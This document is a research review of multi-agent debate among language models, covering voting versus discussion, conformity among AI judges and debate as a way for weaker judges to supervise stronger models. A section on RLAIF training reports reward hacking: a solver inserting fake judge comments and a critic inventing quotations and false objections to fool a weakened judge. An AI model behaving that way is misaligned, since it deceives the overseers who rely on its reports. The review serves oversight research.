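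Suppose the critique in the earlier example adds five more units of weight, split 4 to 1 in favour of the right answer. The weights become 13 and 7, and belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65%. If the critique keeps the same advantage over the current belief, the next two rounds add only 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, because each addition is a smaller share of the total.

Liu and colleagues trained a model by having it answer a maths problem several times, showing it two of its solutions that reached different answers, and rewarding it if its next answer was right. With ordinary training, five copies of Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% on four sets of maths problems by voting and 53.6% after one round of debate. With the new training, they averaged 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after debate, a gain of 4.9 points from discussion.

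Most of that gain came from three sets of competition problems with 30 or 40 questions each. On the fourth set, which has 500 questions, discussion added only 0.2 points. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about 1.3 points. The results are still good evidence that models can learn to benefit from discussion, particularly on hard problems.

### A theorem in favour of discussion

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves that discussion among agents can beat a vote on their first answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions. Agents' responses must depend on a hidden idea of what the question is about, and once that idea is known, the earlier discussion must not help predict what an agent will say next. At least one starting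 response must also fit the true idea better than any false one. Under these and some further technical conditions, the agents' updates amplify that response.

The two theorems are consistent because they assume different ways of updating. In the 60% example, 99% of the time at least one of the five agents gives the right answer, yet the average belief does not improve. A right answer in the group is therefore not enough if agents only count answers. They must also be able to tell that the reasoning behind it fits the question better.

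Yoa and colleagues compared ordinary debate with voting on three sets of maths questions, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. Three agents debated for two rounds, while the vote used seven independent answers. Debate won one of the six comparisons, tied one and lost four. The win was on the hardest problems, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% with debate and 84.7% with voting.

They had more success with a system that discusses only doubtful answers. One agent answers first, and if the model gave that answer a high enough probability, the system stops. Otherwise, the agent consults other agents one at a time. In all six comparisons, this system matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.2 points. On one question set, Gemini used about 1,100 tokens (pieces of text) per question with this system, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for ordinary debate.

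### Conformity among newer models

Agents can also abandon right answers because others disagree. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied this with judges from seven companies, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5-Turbo. The judges decided whether programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds of discussion in which each saw the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. Shu ran each program on a full set of tests to find the right answer.

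| 291 programs | Unanimous verdicts | Majority right | Wrong majorities | Wrong and unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | 91.8% | 24 | 8 |
| After three rounds | 99.3% | 92.4% | 22 | 22 |

Discussion produced almost complete agreement but corrected only two verdicts. In the first round, 96% of the judges who changed their minds moved towards the majority they had seen. Since majorities were usually right, many of these changes were probably improvements. But some judges gave up correct objections, including one that had found a real bug and then wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

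Judges differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. In the first round, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 26.1%. When Shu replaced the other judges' verdicts with random ones, the ranking of judges by how often they changed barely moved, and about 90% of the changes still followed the majority shown.

Conformity does not explain all of the agreement, however. On 280 programs, Shu compared a full round of discussion with versions that left out some or all of the information from other judges:

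| What the judges saw on the second look | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First look) | 43% |
| No other verdicts | 84% |
| Random verdicts | 78% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 90% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

Simply asking the judges to look again produced most of the agreement. The other judges' reasons added only about four points, so persuasion seems to have played a small part. The final agreement was much weaker evidence than seven independent verdicts would have been, as in an information cascade.

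Losing disagreement mattered less for these 291 programs than the jump to unanimity suggests. Before discussion, majorities were wrong on 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones, so a split was only a weak sign of error. But these programs were unusually easy, because Shu had to drop 309 others for which a judge gave an unreadable response. Across all 600 programs, close votes before discussion were a useful guide to which programs needed another check, because four-to-three majorities were right 65% of the time and larger majorities were right 86% of the time.

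### More rounds or more voters

Adding agents usually helps more than adding rounds of discussion. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested groups of Llama 3 agents on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as discussion went from one round to ten, and to rise slightly as the group grew from one agent to ten. On the competition problems, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, even for models trained to debate. They attribute this to smaller gains from each new critique and to answers becoming more alike, which leaves fewer independent opinions in the final vote.

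In Shu's experiment, 93% of the total rise in unanimity came in the first round, so limiting the debate to one round would have preserved little disagreement. Shu also replaced one judge's vote at a time with the result of running a fifth of the tests on each program. Before discussion, this changed the majority verdict on two programs, correctly both times. After one round it changed none, because a single vote can reverse a four-to-three majority but not a unanimous verdict. A team that wants to use both discussion and tests should therefore save the first verdicts and test the programs that split the judges before discussion starts.

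## Does debate help a weaker judge, and do extra rounds matter?

A judged debate ends with a judge's decision instead of a vote, and the judge may know less than the debaters. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions that people could not settle alone.

Proponents of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose a model presents a 40-step proof with a mistake in step 17. The judge may be unable to check all 40 steps, but an opposing model can point to step 17, so the judge has to check only that one. If honest arguments win debates this way, training models to win would also train them to tell the truth. This approach fails if the judge can't check the disputed step, or if a dishonest argument is so convoluted that the opponent can't show where it goes wrong.

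Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer. In many experiments the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy measures the effect of adding an opponent.

Many early experiments used questions about a long text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped judges when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Many errors in that study's human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026). Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that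 debates between models also beat consultancy. Accuracy reached 75.6% with a strong model as judge, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues got weaker results for debate on tasks such as maths and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered the question without one. A debater who quotes a passage the judge can't see gives the judge new evidence, so the earlier successes don't show that debate helps a judge who already has all the evidence.

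### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judges who had all the evidence. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the two then argued for two rounds. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the strong model defended the same solution without a critic. This consultancy is a fairer baseline than the usual one because no model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen.

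The researchers knew the right verdicts from hidden tests for 976 programming problems and from the answer grids for 120 puzzles. The table shows how often each judge was wrong, either by approving a wrong solution or by rejecting a right one:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
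| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the score changed by 1.4 points or less, which could be chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the original prompt had made the judge perform badly in consultancy. They consider the smaller figure more reliable.

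Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. The Qwen3.5-35B judge caught about 39% of them in consultancy and about 67% in debate, while rejecting right solutions about equally often in both. Adding a second consultant to write and defend another solution produced no such gain, so giving the judge more to read does not explain the result.

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, one program was supposed to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total size. The judge approved it after trying the sample inputs. When the critic pointed out that the program accepted totals that no tree could have, the judge made up a new input, traced the code and found the mistake.

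In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied, wrongly, that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

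Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, and no person has verified the figures on checking, which come from another model's reading of the transcripts.

Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict on 94–99% of questions whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's first message. For the larger Qwen pairing, one critique cost about $0.02 a question and a full debate about $0.06. In the smallest pairing, the extra speeches led the judge to approve 104 solutions it would otherwise have rejected and reject 28 it would have approved, but its error rate barely changed.

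Using a better judge can also provide much of the benefit of debate. When the researchers replaced the smaller judge with Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5%. Both judges scored 83–84% in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded what judges believed before and after a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the assigned sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

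In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research and decided such flights were not viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, and its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

The study analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments. The reported changes of mind are enough to work out the correction and damage rates for the main comparison, and for two of the models that judged the same debates:

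| Judge and method | Judgments | Right, before → after | *d* | *h* | *d*/*h* | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 35.2% | 10.5% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| People, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.0% | 43.9% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 190 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 198 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 43.3% | 1.2% | 36 | 5.6 |

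Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of people's mistakes than debate did, but it did not improve accuracy because it also led people to abandon 18 of their 41 right answers. Debate led people to abandon 4 of 38. The opponent in a debate helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from switching. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate. Because accuracy did not improve along with confidence, the consultancy result looks like entrenchment.

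The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but with samples this small, the final gap between the two groups (58% against 49%) could be. People who started with a false belief about the general topic were still wrong more than half the time, although their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as people did, but far more of its initial answers were right, so that rate produced more new errors. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed answers in each direction at the same rates as before, the debate would have lowered their accuracy by about four points. Much of the difference between people and Claude therefore comes from their initial accuracy. GPT-5.2 started at almost the same accuracy as Claude and improved,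 so high initial accuracy does not rule out a gain. Three other large models showed no significant change.

Debate lowered the accuracy of all three small open models, but only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant. The order of the speeches influenced Gemma more than their content, since it was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when the argument for the false one did.

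In another version, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Claude moved further towards whichever belief it was assigned, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to an assigned belief may be following instructions.

### Training models with an AI judge

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train a model as well as to decide single cases. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model answers questions, an AI judge scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to please the judge with wrong answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5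 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They compared three versions:

- **One turn:** a solver answers and the judge scores the answer.
- **Two turns:** a critic responds to the answer before the judge decides.
- **Three turns:** the solver also replies to the critic.

The same model learned both roles, solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The critic received the rest, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

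With one turn, the judge's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. The solver learned to add comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With two turns, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with two turns, 72.6% with one, and 77.3% with training on the known answers. Keeping the gains matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because developers who need an AI judge usually have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

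The third turn did not improve results with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, three turns did better than two, and two did better than one. With three turns, the weakened judge trained a solver almost as accurate as the one the ordinary judge had trained with two.

With Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, the critic learned to routinely make up quotations from the solver's answer or falsely claim that the solver had misread the question. In the third turn, the solver responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The researchers write that these behaviours are "not what we would have hoped for".

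They also found it hard to train a critic to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned to judge solutions correctly when rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent.

### Can a persuasive debater mislead the judge?

A debater rewarded for winning has no direct reason to be honest. If false arguments persuade as well as true ones, more skilful debaters could make judges less accurate.

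In a tournament among 20 debaters, Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were better at winning, and that the side arguing for the truth had an advantage. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, after training models to win.

The 2026 training results are more worrying. Without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic won on almost all problems because the judge favoured long critiques. They think models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

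These findings are compatible because the judges had different means of checking. In debates about a hidden text, researchers let the debaters cite verified quotations, so an invented quotation would stand out. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge could see the solver's answer but could barely examine it. A simple program could have compared the critic's quotations with that answer and flagged the invented ones, but false claims about the mathematics would need a different check.

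Word limits are another remedy. With a limit of up to 150 words, the critic no longer overwhelmed the judge, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. A judge's mistakes can also matter less in training than in a single case. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it succeeded, yet the solver improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. The solver can learn from an unfair judge as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones, but that doesn't help a person who needs a verdict on one answer.

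### What a further round can add

The first critique helped because it gave the judge a fault to look for. Rebuttals added little in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the critics had not been trained to win and could agree with a solution they thought was right. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, critics gained by attacking every answer, and the weakened judge often believed their bluffs. The solver's rebuttal could then point out something the judge had missed, such as a false quotation. This would explain why rebuttals were more valuable in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, although neither experiment tested the explanation directly.

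Carro and colleagues let some people discuss the question in small groups after reading a debate, though they did not vary the length of the debates themselves. Accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The discussion gave people little new evidence because everyone in the group had already read the same arguments.

More rounds can also cause right answers to fail. Zhang and colleagues analyse a reviewer who puts a series of checks to a model, accepts its claim after enough passes and rejects it at the first failure. A true claim can fail a check if the model explains it badly or the reviewer makes a mistake. Suppose that a false claim passes each check half the time and a true one 95% of the time, independently of the other checks:

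| Checks required | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 59.9% |

The best number of checks depends on which mistake does more harm. In this model, a request for clarification alone does not count as evidence, though it may help decide what to check next. By the same reasoning, a rebuttal that repeats an earlier argument should not make a judge more confident.

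Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic with the judge on a small sample of cases with known answers before using debate. A team that also records the judge's verdict after each round in this sample will see which rounds correct mistakes and which can be left out.
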